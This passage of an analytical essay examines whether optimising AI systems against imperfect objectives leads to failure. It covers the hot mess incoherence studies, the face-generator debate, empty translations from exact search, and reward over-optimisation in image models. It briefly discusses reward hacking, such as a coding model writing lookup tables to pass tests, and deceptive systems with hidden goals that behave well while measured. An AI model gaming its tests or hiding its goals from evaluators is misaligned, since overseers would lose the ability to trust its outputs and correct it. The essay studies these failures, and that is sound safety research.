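If Turner is right, the divergence claim can be true of a fixed evaluation without applying to the agent, because the agent isn't maximising that evaluation. The difficulty claim would also be weaker, because a more powerful search by the agent wouldn't require a more accurate evaluation.

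Critics replied that an agent doing something difficult, however it works internally, must still select very strongly among a huge number of possible plans. If it can't copy existing behaviour or get enough practice, it has to predict the results of its plans and compare them using a learned estimate of value, which might also have exploitable errors. Instilling exactly the right values may be as unrealistic as finding a perfect evaluator, and an agent with the wrong values might compete with humans for resources.

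Turner argues that an agent's values needn't be perfect, and that many arguments to the contrary assume an agent that maximises an evaluation. He supports this mainly with plausible accounts of how training might go. These accounts show that the usual argument is incomplete, but not that a very capable agent trained this way would keep the intended values.

*The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, applies similar reasoning to how developers train language models. A brute-force search for the program that gets the most reward-button presses would probably find one that seizes the button. Reinforcement learning from human ratings instead strengthens behaviour that the model has already tried, often with a limit on the model's KL divergence from the base distribution. The optimist thinks this is fairly safe if the model got most of its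 abilities from imitating human text and reinforcement only steers them. The optimist accepts that extreme optimisation would be dangerous, but says that developers aren't applying it.

The pessimist replies that the trained models seem good because training selected them for *seeming* good. He also suggests that a survivable future might require specifying 100 bits of information about an AI's goals, which means hitting a target that covers about one part in 10³⁰ of the possibilities. A few bits of progress would then hardly matter. The optimist doubts that the target is so small. She asks how much it would matter if a plausible reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play got some of it wrong.

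A limit on KL divergence offers less protection than the optimist implies. A model that always did something its base version did once in a billion attempts would have a KL divergence of about 21 nats. A limit of 10 nats would rule that out, but it would still allow the model to do the same thing about half the time.

### What buyers would pay for

Developers might also avoid building extreme maximisers because nobody would want to buy them. Grace describes a system made from a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without searching for strange new ways to tidy or tending to turn itself into a more single-minded agent. She calls such systems *weak pseudo-agents* because they tend to bring about a goal without taking every opportunity to pursue it.

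Customers have some reason to want more than this, since a system that works out its own strategy saves them effort. But if strong maximisers tend to do things their users didn't intend, they should cause small, annoying failures as well as catastrophic ones. Grace compares them to employees who pursue a company's success in unforeseen ways, when employers would often rather have people who follow the rules. Even a well-behaved system is worth less to a customer who can't verify what it will do. She therefore expects the market to favour moderate goal pursuit, though probably more than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

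This argument is consistent with the divergence claim. Its premise is that optimising too hard for an imperfect goal gives bad results, and its conclusion is that people will stop before the results get very bad.

Jenner and Treutlein think this depends on what customers ask for. A system can drive a car across town without inventing anything. But a system that reliably does something nobody has ever managed, such as preventing all disease, must find new methods almost by definition, whether or not it maximises anything. Competition also makes tasks harder. An AI that places political advertisements effectively might win an election without doing anything dangerous, but once the other party has one too, winning means beating an opponent with equally good AI.

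Critics of this view agree that people are unlikely to deploy a system they know will have terrible results, but worry that people won't know. Conditions might deteriorate too gradually for anyone to notice, or safety methods that had worked well might suddenly fail once systems reach some level of capability. Customers can refuse to buy a system that keeps making visible mistakes, but a system that hacked its sensors would look like a good product.

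## The view that failures become erratic, not aimed at a wrong goal

Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump is dangerous because it pursues one badly stated goal with complete consistency. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that capable AI will behave like that. His "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single consistent set of goals explains less of what they do. He argues that people are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they change their objectives and sabotage themselves all the time. When language models do something unexpected, it usually depends on trivial details like the phrasing of a prompt.

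If he is right, a slightly wrong goal is less frightening, because it leads to disaster only if a system pursues it relentlessly. Incoherence should also be obvious throughout development, whereas a coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference between its goal and the intended one mattered.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 acquaintances who had backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed a total of 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people then ranked everything by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, so it isn't clear what that ranking measured.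 Sohl-Dickstein suggests that clever behaviour may just look incoherent to people who can't follow it.

He also concedes that a less coherent system could still achieve more. He treats effectiveness as roughly a system's raw capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability doubles while that fraction falls from 80% to 60%, effectiveness still rises by half. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that the better question is how much a system influences its environment. For example, people may be less coherent than sea anemones, but they are a greater threat to sea anemones than sea anemones are to them.

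### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these rankings with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 when its average answer is correct.

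Suppose two models repeatedly take a ten-question test with four options per question, and each answers wrongly 40% of the time. The consistent model always gets the same six questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other four. The erratic model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

The Brier score, one of the study's measures, represents an answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, then adds up the squared differences from the correct answer. A wrong answer scores 2, because it is off by one on both the correct option and the chosen one. Both models answer wrongly 40% of the time, so their average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

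The consistent model's answers never vary, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic model's average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and about 0.13 on each wrong one. Its squared bias is 0.4² + 3 × 0.13², or about 0.21, and its variance is 0.59, which gives an error-incoherence of 73%. Asking the erratic model many times and taking its most common answer would nearly always give the right one, but the same method would not change the consistent model's answer.

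### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. All can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

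In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. The researchers therefore compared shorter and longer attempts by the same model at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. That would be a property of the questions, whichever model answered them. The correlation still holds, but the experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the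 incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors build up over a long sequence unless something corrects them. But systematic errors also build up, and in the simplest case they do so faster. If every step adds the same small systematic error and an independent random one, a sequence 100 times as long has 100 times the variance but 10,000 times the squared bias. There must be another cause, perhaps an early random choice that sends the model down a different path.

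The results on model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network predicted a step, took it, and predicted the next from its new position. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

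RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the smaller networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined towards some other goal. Their improvement is therefore little evidence of whether a capable system would have the right goal. RobertM also thinks the "Hot Mess" paper's summary gives too much prominence to cases where larger models were more incoherent. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions, and some of the rises elsewhere look like noise.

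In reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points and said that "coherence" had been a confusing name for the consistency of errors across attempts. In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still argue that making models larger won't eliminate incoherence.

Proponents of this view also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. A language model is a system that moves from state to state as it writes, and only a tiny fraction of such systems reliably optimise a fixed goal. But only a tiny fraction write grammatical English either, as RobertM points out, and training routinely produces those. The rarity of optimisers therefore doesn't show that reliably pursuing a goal is harder to learn than having the right goal.

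### What a share of the error leaves out

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how much harm the errors do. Suppose a model has an error of 0.2 on one task, half of it variance, so its squared bias is 0.1. On a harder task its error is 0.8, and 80% of that is variance. A larger share of its error is now erratic, but its squared bias has risen to 0.16. A better model might have an error of only 0.02 on the harder task, with a squared bias of 0.015. That model would be much safer, even though its failures would be mostly systematic.

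Error-incoherence can also rise just because a model gets more answers right. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and a model gets it right with probability p. The model's error under the Brier score is 2(1 − p) and its squared bias is 2(1 − p)², so its error-incoherence is p. If the model improves from 10% right to 60% right, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 60%. Once the model always gets the question right, the question adds no error to the total. Some of the contrast between easy and hard questions could therefore come from ordinary improvement.

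This also means that a model that sabotaged a task 40% of the time, in the same way each time, would count as mostly incoherent. The effect is stronger with the study's main measure, which uses KL divergence instead of squared differences. On that measure, if a model answers with a single letter and its most common answer is the right one, its error-incoherence is close to 100%, even if all its wrong answers are the same.

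Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size. They also argue that a perfectly coherent model can give varying answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, that were meant to rule out both explanations. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another language model sort the replies into incompatible positions.

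The 16 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 1.06 positions per question. These included Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which are much newer than the models Hägele and colleagues tested. Versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on a narrow set of examples did far worse. One of them, trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?"

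The newer models' results are evidence against the idea that capable models are incoherent in general. But developers train models to answer this kind of question consistently, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, and the questions don't require long sequences of actions. The strongest evidence for the hot mess view comes from long tasks, but it also comes from models released in 2025 and may not hold for later models, which developers have trained to work for much longer.

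Developers can also reduce the scatter. In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, allowing more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and left bias unchanged. For the erratic model in the ten-question test, averaging 32 attempts would cut error-incoherence from 73% to about 8%. Averaging is harder when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a database, because the agent can't undo it and try again.

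A deceptive system is a harder case. RobertM objected that a system with a hidden goal could behave well while it was being measured, apart from some random mistakes. One of the researchers replied that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct by the definition of bias, but the bias would show up only in a test where the system acted on its hidden goal.

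### Why goal specification matters more on this view

Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They think this expectation makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important relative to other alignment work.

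Their reason comes from splitting bias again:

bias = bias(mesa) + bias(spec)

The mesa term is the average gap between what a model does and its training objective. The spec term is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The researchers measured bias only on tasks with clear targets, such as a correct answer or a set of unit tests, and they believe the spec term was negligible on these tasks. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence for or against the divergence claim, which concerns what happens when a specification differs from intent.

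One worry is that the spec term will come to dominate if the specification is poor. As models become more capable, they get better at doing what they were trained to do, so both variance and the mesa term should shrink towards zero. This doesn't correct the specification, so the error that remains is the square of the spec term. Error-incoherence then falls to zero, which means a capable enough system with a badly specified goal would fail consistently.

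The hot mess view therefore mainly challenges fears about mesa-optimisers, which competently pursue goals that differ from their training objective. Even if it is right, systems could still competently pursue a bad objective that developers did train them on. The view also gives the difficulty claim some support, because as a model gets better at following its training objective, a larger share of its remaining error comes from mistakes in that objective.

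Erratic behaviour also gives little protection when a search selects among a model's outputs. Suppose one in every hundred programs a coding model writes is a lookup table like the one Codex produced, the rest are real attempts at the task, and lookup tables always score highest on the visible tests. More than 99% of the time, a set of 500 independent programs would include at least one lookup table, and best-of-n selection would choose it, even though the model writes them only occasionally and at random.

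## Face generators: sampling a likely image versus maximising a score

Grace's comparison with faces came from a website that shows a new computer-generated portrait each time the page loads. Almost none of the portraits she had seen there were badly malformed, although one face was made of neon green goo. She argued that forgetting the nose is a mistake children make when drawing from memory, not one that a system makes after training on many photographs.

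Soares replied on Twitter, "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but thought that if someone asked it for the most face-like thing possible, the result wouldn't look much like a human face.

Several people objected that face generators don't look for the most face-like image. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, argued that Soares had misunderstood how they work, and that giving them more computing power just makes the faces more realistic. Leo Gao, who had led the experiments on over-optimising reward models, defended Soares. Gao said that if a system is trying to achieve something, the highest-scoring option matters, not the typical one.

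### How a generator makes a face

The website used a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a pair of networks that developers train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images, and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator rates its images higher. After training, developers can make a new face without the discriminator by running the generator once on new random numbers.

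Training a GAN involves raising a score, but the discriminator, which gives the score, keeps changing. If the generator finds a strange pattern that fools the discriminator, the next round of training teaches the discriminator to reject it. One participant in the discussion predicted that the faces would turn weird if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator.

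Most newer image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise. During training, developers mix a real photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

As t increases, α gets smaller relative to σ, until the mixture is almost all noise. The network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove a little of it, usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this many times.

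The network's estimate also shows which small changes would make the noisy image more probable. The sampler makes these changes, but the fresh noise keeps it from settling on the most probable image. The two effects balance, so if the network is accurate, each kind of image appears about as often as it does in the training data. Some samplers add no fresh noise and compensate by making the changes half as strong.

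Gradient ascent on a classifier's score starts with any image, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the "face" score, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure keeps the image looking like a photograph. Cannell agreed that the method works badly with an ordinary classifier, because it learns the boundaries between categories and not everything that makes an image realistic.

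### Guidance mixes the two

A diffusion model trained on all sorts of pictures needs some way to produce a face when a user asks for one. In *classifier guidance*, the sampler adds a push towards a higher classifier score at each denoising step. The push has an adjustable strength w, and the result is roughly a sample from a distribution proportional to

p(x) × p(face | x)ʷ

Here p(x) is the probability of the image without guidance, and p(face | x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it shows a face. When w is 1, this is Bayes' rule for the probability of an image given that it shows a face. A larger w gives the classifier more influence than Bayes' rule does.

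Suppose ordinary portraits are 10,000 times as common in the base distribution as some strange images, and the classifier gives the portraits a 90% chance of being faces and the strange images nearly 100%. With w at 1, portraits are still 9,000 times as common as the strange images. With w at 10, they are about 3,500 times as common. With w at 100, the strange images are nearly four times as common as the portraits.

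Systems that work from written prompts usually don't use a separate classifier. Instead, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two estimates.

Cannell's claim that generators don't maximise face-likeness at all needs qualifying when they use guidance. Gao pointed out that guidance does put optimisation pressure on the score, while the base distribution constrains the image. He compared this to training a language model to write better essays with a penalty on its KL divergence from the base model.

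### Three images that could be called the most face-like

One participant took "most face-like" to mean the image at the centre of the generator's *latent space*, the space of possible lists of random numbers it can take as input. The numbers follow a bell curve around zero, so a list of zeros is the most probable input. The participant gave the GAN StyleGAN2 a list of zeros and posted the result, an ordinary human face.

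The ordinary face is good evidence that the generator works well even on an unusual input. StyleGAN2 takes a list of 512 random numbers, which almost always lies between 20 and 25 standard deviations from the centre, so it almost never receives an input near zero. But the face didn't meet Soares's challenge, because nobody had searched for a high face score.

The most probable input also does not necessarily give the most probable image. Suppose a generator spreads 4% of its inputs, all from near the centre, over a wide range of faces, and another 1%, from further out, over a range a hundredth as wide. Images in the narrow range then have 25 times the probability density, even though their inputs were less probable.

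The participant expected that setting the input noise to zero would work for diffusion models too, but showed only the StyleGAN2 face. *Devil is in the Details* (2025), a paper on diffusion models and closely related models, gives some reason to doubt this. In these models, scaling the starting noise up or down changes how much detail the image has, and images with higher density tend to be smoother. Setting the noise to zero scales it down as far as possible, so it might produce an unusually smooth face.

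Another approach is to look for the image with the highest probability density under the model. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) did this by running the sampler normally down to a chosen noise level, then adding no more noise while keeping the steps towards higher density at full strength. Switching early, while the image was mostly noise, produced blank images. Switching midway produced cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and switching late produced blurred pictures.

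These images had far higher densities than anything the ordinary sampler produced. In a test on small pictures, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher density than the image found by climbing. The method finds the exact maximum only when the data follow a bell curve, so the true maximum for faces might look different. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces, and the model's estimate of their density rose every time. Across 1,344 images, the estimated density had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size. But the images ranged from sharp to heavily blurred, so the blurring itself probably explains much of the correlation.

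A model can hardly ever produce its most probable images, for the same reason that a biased coin hardly ever produces its most probable sequence. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But there are more than 10²⁹⁰ sequences with 600 heads, so a person tossing the coin will see close to 600 heads and, in practice, never 1,000. A blank or blurred face is like the all-heads sequence. Each sharp face is less probable, but sharp faces vary in so many details that together they account for nearly all the probability.

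Soares most plausibly meant the image that gets the highest score from a classifier or discriminator. His supporters predicted that it would look horrifying, though one admitted he hadn't tried it. The prediction is safe for ordinary classifiers, but the highest-scoring images look much better for some classifiers trained to resist small changes to an image.

A GAN's discriminator is a poor choice for this test, because its job is to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. In theory, the best possible discriminator gives an image the rating

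p(real) / (p(real) + p(generated))

where the two terms are the image's probability densities among real photographs and among the generator's outputs. If the generator matched the photographs perfectly, every face would get 50% and the discriminator couldn't rank them at all. And for images that neither source produces, training doesn't determine the rating. A search over all possible images would mostly be looking at those.

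### The most probable translation

Gao made a similar point about writing, claiming that a language model's most probable essay is a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word over and over. He gave no evidence, but translation researchers had already measured something close to it.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) studied networks that translated English into German. Such a network gives a probability to each successive word (or piece of a word), and the probability of the whole translation is the product of these. Translation systems at the time usually searched for a probable translation with *beam search*, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a slower algorithm that always finds the most probable complete translation. Every extra word lowers the probability, so the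 algorithm can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

They tried three search methods on 2,169 sentences. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
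| Beam search keeping 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation under the model was empty, and the usual search methods gave decent translations only because they failed to find it.

The cause was a bias towards short outputs. Suppose a network gives each correct word a probability of 70%, and gives a probability of one in 100,000 to stopping before it has written anything. A correct ten-word translation has a probability of about 3%, so it is much more probable than an empty one. A correct 40-word translation has a probability of less than one in a million, so it is less probable than an empty one. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 words or word pieces. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out very short translations, the most probable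 of those remaining still tended to be much too short.

Searching more had started to make translations worse well before the search became exact. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, reports that one network translated best when beam search kept ten candidates. With more candidates, quality fell as translations became too short. This is over-optimisation, with the model's own probability as the proxy.

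The networks often gave a good translation a high probability. In an example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the empty output ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) describes one remedy, which favours a translation that resembles many other probable ones. An empty output resembles none of them, so this method rejects it, however probable it is.

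Correcting for length also helped. On the roughly half of the sentences that Stahlberg and Byrne could search this way, exact search had a BLEU score of 27.2, against 37.0 for beam search. Dividing the log-probability by the translation's length raised exact search to 36.4. They considered this fix unsatisfactory, because the network's probabilities were still wrong and the BLEU score was still slightly below that of beam search. But it shows that nearly all the damage came from one identifiable flaw in the score being maximised, and that even unlimited search did little harm once they had corrected it.

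All these figures describe networks from 2019 or earlier, not today's translation systems. Even then, better learning had reduced the problem, though an empty translation was still the most probable output of a larger, more carefully tuned network 25.8% of the time.

### What each side got right

Grace's evidence supports her claim. Face generators learned a complicated concept from examples without dropping any of its main features, and people who expected learned values to lack whole components should take that seriously. One of her defenders pointed out that she never claimed a discriminator would withstand a determined search for its mistakes.

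Soares was asking about maximising a score, and the quality of ordinary samples is little evidence about that. A generator can produce good samples even if it is wrong about images it almost never produces, but a score has to be right about every image a search can reach, including ones that no photographer or generator would ever make. Even choosing the highest-scoring of a million generated faces is much safer than gradient ascent, because the chosen face is still an image the generator occasionally makes.

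Another of Soares's defenders said that nobody makes faces by maximising a classifier's score, because everyone knows it would fail. Cannell called this something of a strawman, because diffusion models don't fail that way. But sampling is enough only for tasks where a typical result will do, such as making a portrait for a user who would accept any realistic face.

Soares's test is also too strict a measure of whether a system understands faces, because failing it shows only that a score is unsafe to maximise. Nobody knows which image would most strongly activate the face-recognition circuits in a human brain, but one commenter expected that it would also look monstrous. If so, people would fail the test even though they know what a face is.

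### Would a planning AI sample or maximise?

Cannell thought that future AI might plan much as diffusion models make pictures. One network would learn to generate realistic sequences of events, and another would score how good they were and guide the first towards good ones. He thought the danger was a realistic plan with a terrible result. In his analogy, a user asks for a picture of a happy person and gets a realistic picture of a corpse, because the scoring network doesn't distinguish between the two.

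Cannell was optimistic about preventing this, since developers could keep improving the judge along with the generator. AI could also recognise images very well long before it could generate realistic ones, which he took as slight evidence that judging plans will be easier than making them. The comparison is weaker for plans whose results are hard to check. But he noted that increasing the judge's influence in existing diffusion planners produces plans that score higher but are less realistic, as the guidance formula would predict.

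Gao's main objection was that staying close to the base distribution gives up quality to keep outputs typical. This does little harm with faces, because the training data contain so many of them. He predicted that if developers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, and then guided it with a face classifier, it would be hard to get a face that wasn't nightmarish. Planners would often lack examples in the same way, because people will want them to do things nobody has done before. Nobody in the discussion reported trying the experiment.

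Cannell replied that a planner could learn new kinds of plan by training on its own simulated attempts. This would let it go beyond what people have done, but would also gradually turn sampling into maximising. Suppose that in each round developers keep the highest-scoring tenth of the plans and retrain the planner to produce only plans like those. If it copied them exactly, after ten rounds it would be sampling from the top ten-billionth of its original plans, about 23 nats from where it started, even though each round would look like ordinary sampling. Cannell accepted that retraining would bias plans towards the judge's target, but thought developers should be able to adjust for it.

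Today's agents already combine the two methods. A language model first learns to imitate text, which makes it a sampler, and then reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever scores well. A search like AIDE's can select further among its outputs at run time.

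## What happens to images when a score is pushed up

Researchers ran versions of Soares's experiment for years before he proposed it. Images suit these experiments because a computer can raise an image's score automatically and anyone can look at the result. Some of the experiments ended in noise, and people often describe the outcome as a drift towards noise, but others ended in a blank white square, misspelt writing, or a recognisable picture of the right object.

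### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used a program that repeatedly made random changes to a collection of images and kept the ones to which an image classifier gave the highest confidence scores for some category. When the program changed pixels independently, the results looked like television static, yet a classifier of handwritten digits was over 99% confident that they were particular digits. When the program had to build images from smooth shapes and repeated patterns, it produced abstract designs. The highest-scoring design for "baseball" was a pattern of red stitching on white. Stitching is enough to tell a baseball from most other things in the classifier's training photographs, so training did little to make the classifier learn what the rest of a ball looks like.

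Arithmetic shows how static can get a high score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of an image's pixel values, and the weights all have the same size w but haphazard signs. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every point. Changing every value by a tiny amount δ in a random direction changes the score by about √150,528 × wδ, or 388wδ, because most of the changes cancel. Changing every value in whichever direction raises the score adds 150,528wδ, 388 times as much. The pattern of changes looks random because it follows the signs of the weights. Real classifiers aren't weighted sums, but they behave enough like them over small changes for the same method to work.

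In this case the noise came from a flaw in the scoring model. Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the flaw by adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra category. The program soon fooled the retrained digit classifier, but it was much less successful with a retrained photograph classifier, whose median confidence in the new fooling images was about 12%, compared with 88% before retraining.

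### When the score asks for noise

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) adjusted the diffusion model Stable Diffusion so that its pictures of animals scored higher on various measures, including file size after JPEG compression. When they rewarded larger files, the model added sharp edges and fine speckle, and eventually drew nothing recognisable.

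JPEG compression saves space where neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and in random noise they don't. Noise was therefore close to the best possible answer when the researchers rewarded larger files, and the model didn't need to exploit a measurement error to reach it. The score didn't measure whether the image still showed the animal. When the researchers rewarded smaller files instead, the same method removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained, which suggests that strong optimisation doesn't push images towards noise regardless of the score.

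A counting experiment gives better evidence for the divergence claim because its score was a serious attempt to measure what the researchers wanted. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, briefly described each image, and the score measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The image generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

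Up to a point, the same kind of training did what the researchers wanted. The original model never successfully drew "a dolphin riding a bike". After training on a range of animals and activities, its pictures matched such prompts much more closely, though nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Images deteriorated later in training, so Black and colleagues looked through saved versions of each model and used the last one from before this began.

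They also trained a model against ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, and checked its images with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. For one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 evaluations, although the images still looked good at 20,000. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, but a single prompt is weak evidence.

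### Four scoring models

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, made the most useful comparison, because they optimised the same kind of generator against four scoring models. They were training a fast image generator to imitate a slow one, and they included a reward in the quantity that training minimised:

loss = imitation error − β × reward

A larger β means more optimisation pressure. Three of the scoring models, ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, were trained on people's choices between images. The fourth, CLIPScore, measures how well an image fits its prompt, using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The researchers then raised the pressure on each score far beyond a sensible level.

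| Scoring model | Effect of too much optimisation |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | Fine, speckled noise |
| HPSv2.1 | Repeated objects and oversaturated colours |
| PickScore | Muted colours |
| CLIPScore | Words from the prompt written into the picture |

Only one of the four led to noise. The writing probably appeared because a picture that contains the word "astronaut" is likely to have "astronaut" in its caption too. LLaVA also processes images with a version of CLIP, which may be why written numbers misled it.

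The noise is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suspect that scoring models fail to detect it because they shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels before rating it. Shrinking a 512-pixel-wide image blends about five pixels into each new one, so light and dark specks largely cancel. But all four models shrink their images, and this doesn't explain why training against ImageReward would add noise, only why a scoring model might fail to penalise it. ImageReward is the only one of the four that didn't start from CLIP, which might matter, but one example isn't enough to tell.

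A second scoring model, HPSv2.1, also failed to detect the problem. On prompts for photographs, its average score for the fast generator rose from 19.2 without reward training to 31.8 after training against ImageReward, even though the images contained noise. Meanwhile, the generator's score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, rose from 19.1 to 42.7. Researchers often check for over-optimisation with a scoring model they didn't train against, but that check fails when both models fail to detect the same flaws.

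At ordinary settings, the rewards improved the images. In one set of comparisons, paid raters preferred the fast generator's images to the slow original's 59% of the time when the reward was CLIPScore and 57% of the time when it was HPSv2.1. But the images from HPSv2.1 training scored much higher on HPSv2.1 than those from CLIPScore training, so HPSv2.1 scores greatly exaggerated the benefit of using it as the reward.

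Li and colleagues also trained an intermediate network to agree with ImageReward's preferences, and optimised the generator against that network instead. The noise disappeared, and the distance from real images fell to 17.2. The intermediate network may have had fewer exploitable flaws, or it may just have put less optimisation pressure on the generator, since the HPSv2.1 scores also rose less.

### Searching without retraining

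Developers can also leave a generator as it is and search for random inputs that lead to high-scoring images. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, apply gradient ascent to the generator's random input instead of to the pixels. ("Noise" in the title means this random input, not visible speckle.)

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, ran this method for 50 steps on each image. When they rewarded darkness, it produced an almost completely black picture, without the white cat mentioned in the prompt. When they rewarded small files, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit faded into nearly blank images. When they optimised an aesthetic score for the prompt "fly", the resulting picture scored highly but showed something other than a fly.

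In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) used trial and error instead of gradient ascent. At every denoising step, their search tries several random inputs, mostly variations on the best one so far, and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. When they allowed large variations, rewarding brightness sometimes produced a completely white image, and rewarding small files sometimes produced a single flat colour. Ramesh and Mardani remark that one could regard this as extreme success, which is reasonable, since a completely white image has the highest possible brightness.

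They found such images only with scores that ignore the prompt, and describe them as occasional. But their averages suggest that the drift was already strong at normal settings. On a small generator, the search raised average brightness from 0.50 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is pure white, which leaves little room for visible content. Choosing the best of four ordinary images raised it only to 0.58. The results were much better with a CLIP-based score that took account of the prompt. The search brought out details such as the curved beak of a kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot, and followed the request "three rockhoppers in a line" more closely.

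None of these searches seems to have ended in static, probably because they could choose only the inputs to the generator, which then produced the image. By contrast, the program that evolved the fooling images could set each pixel directly.

Images made this way can still drift from what the generator normally produces. Tang and colleagues knew their method carried this risk, so they discouraged improbable inputs. Zhai and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because even a tiny change to the input can produce a very different image. With Tang and colleagues' method, the average drift kept growing as the search went on. Zhai and colleagues' own method, MIRA, penalises drift in the images rather than improbable inputs, and its drift stayed near zero.

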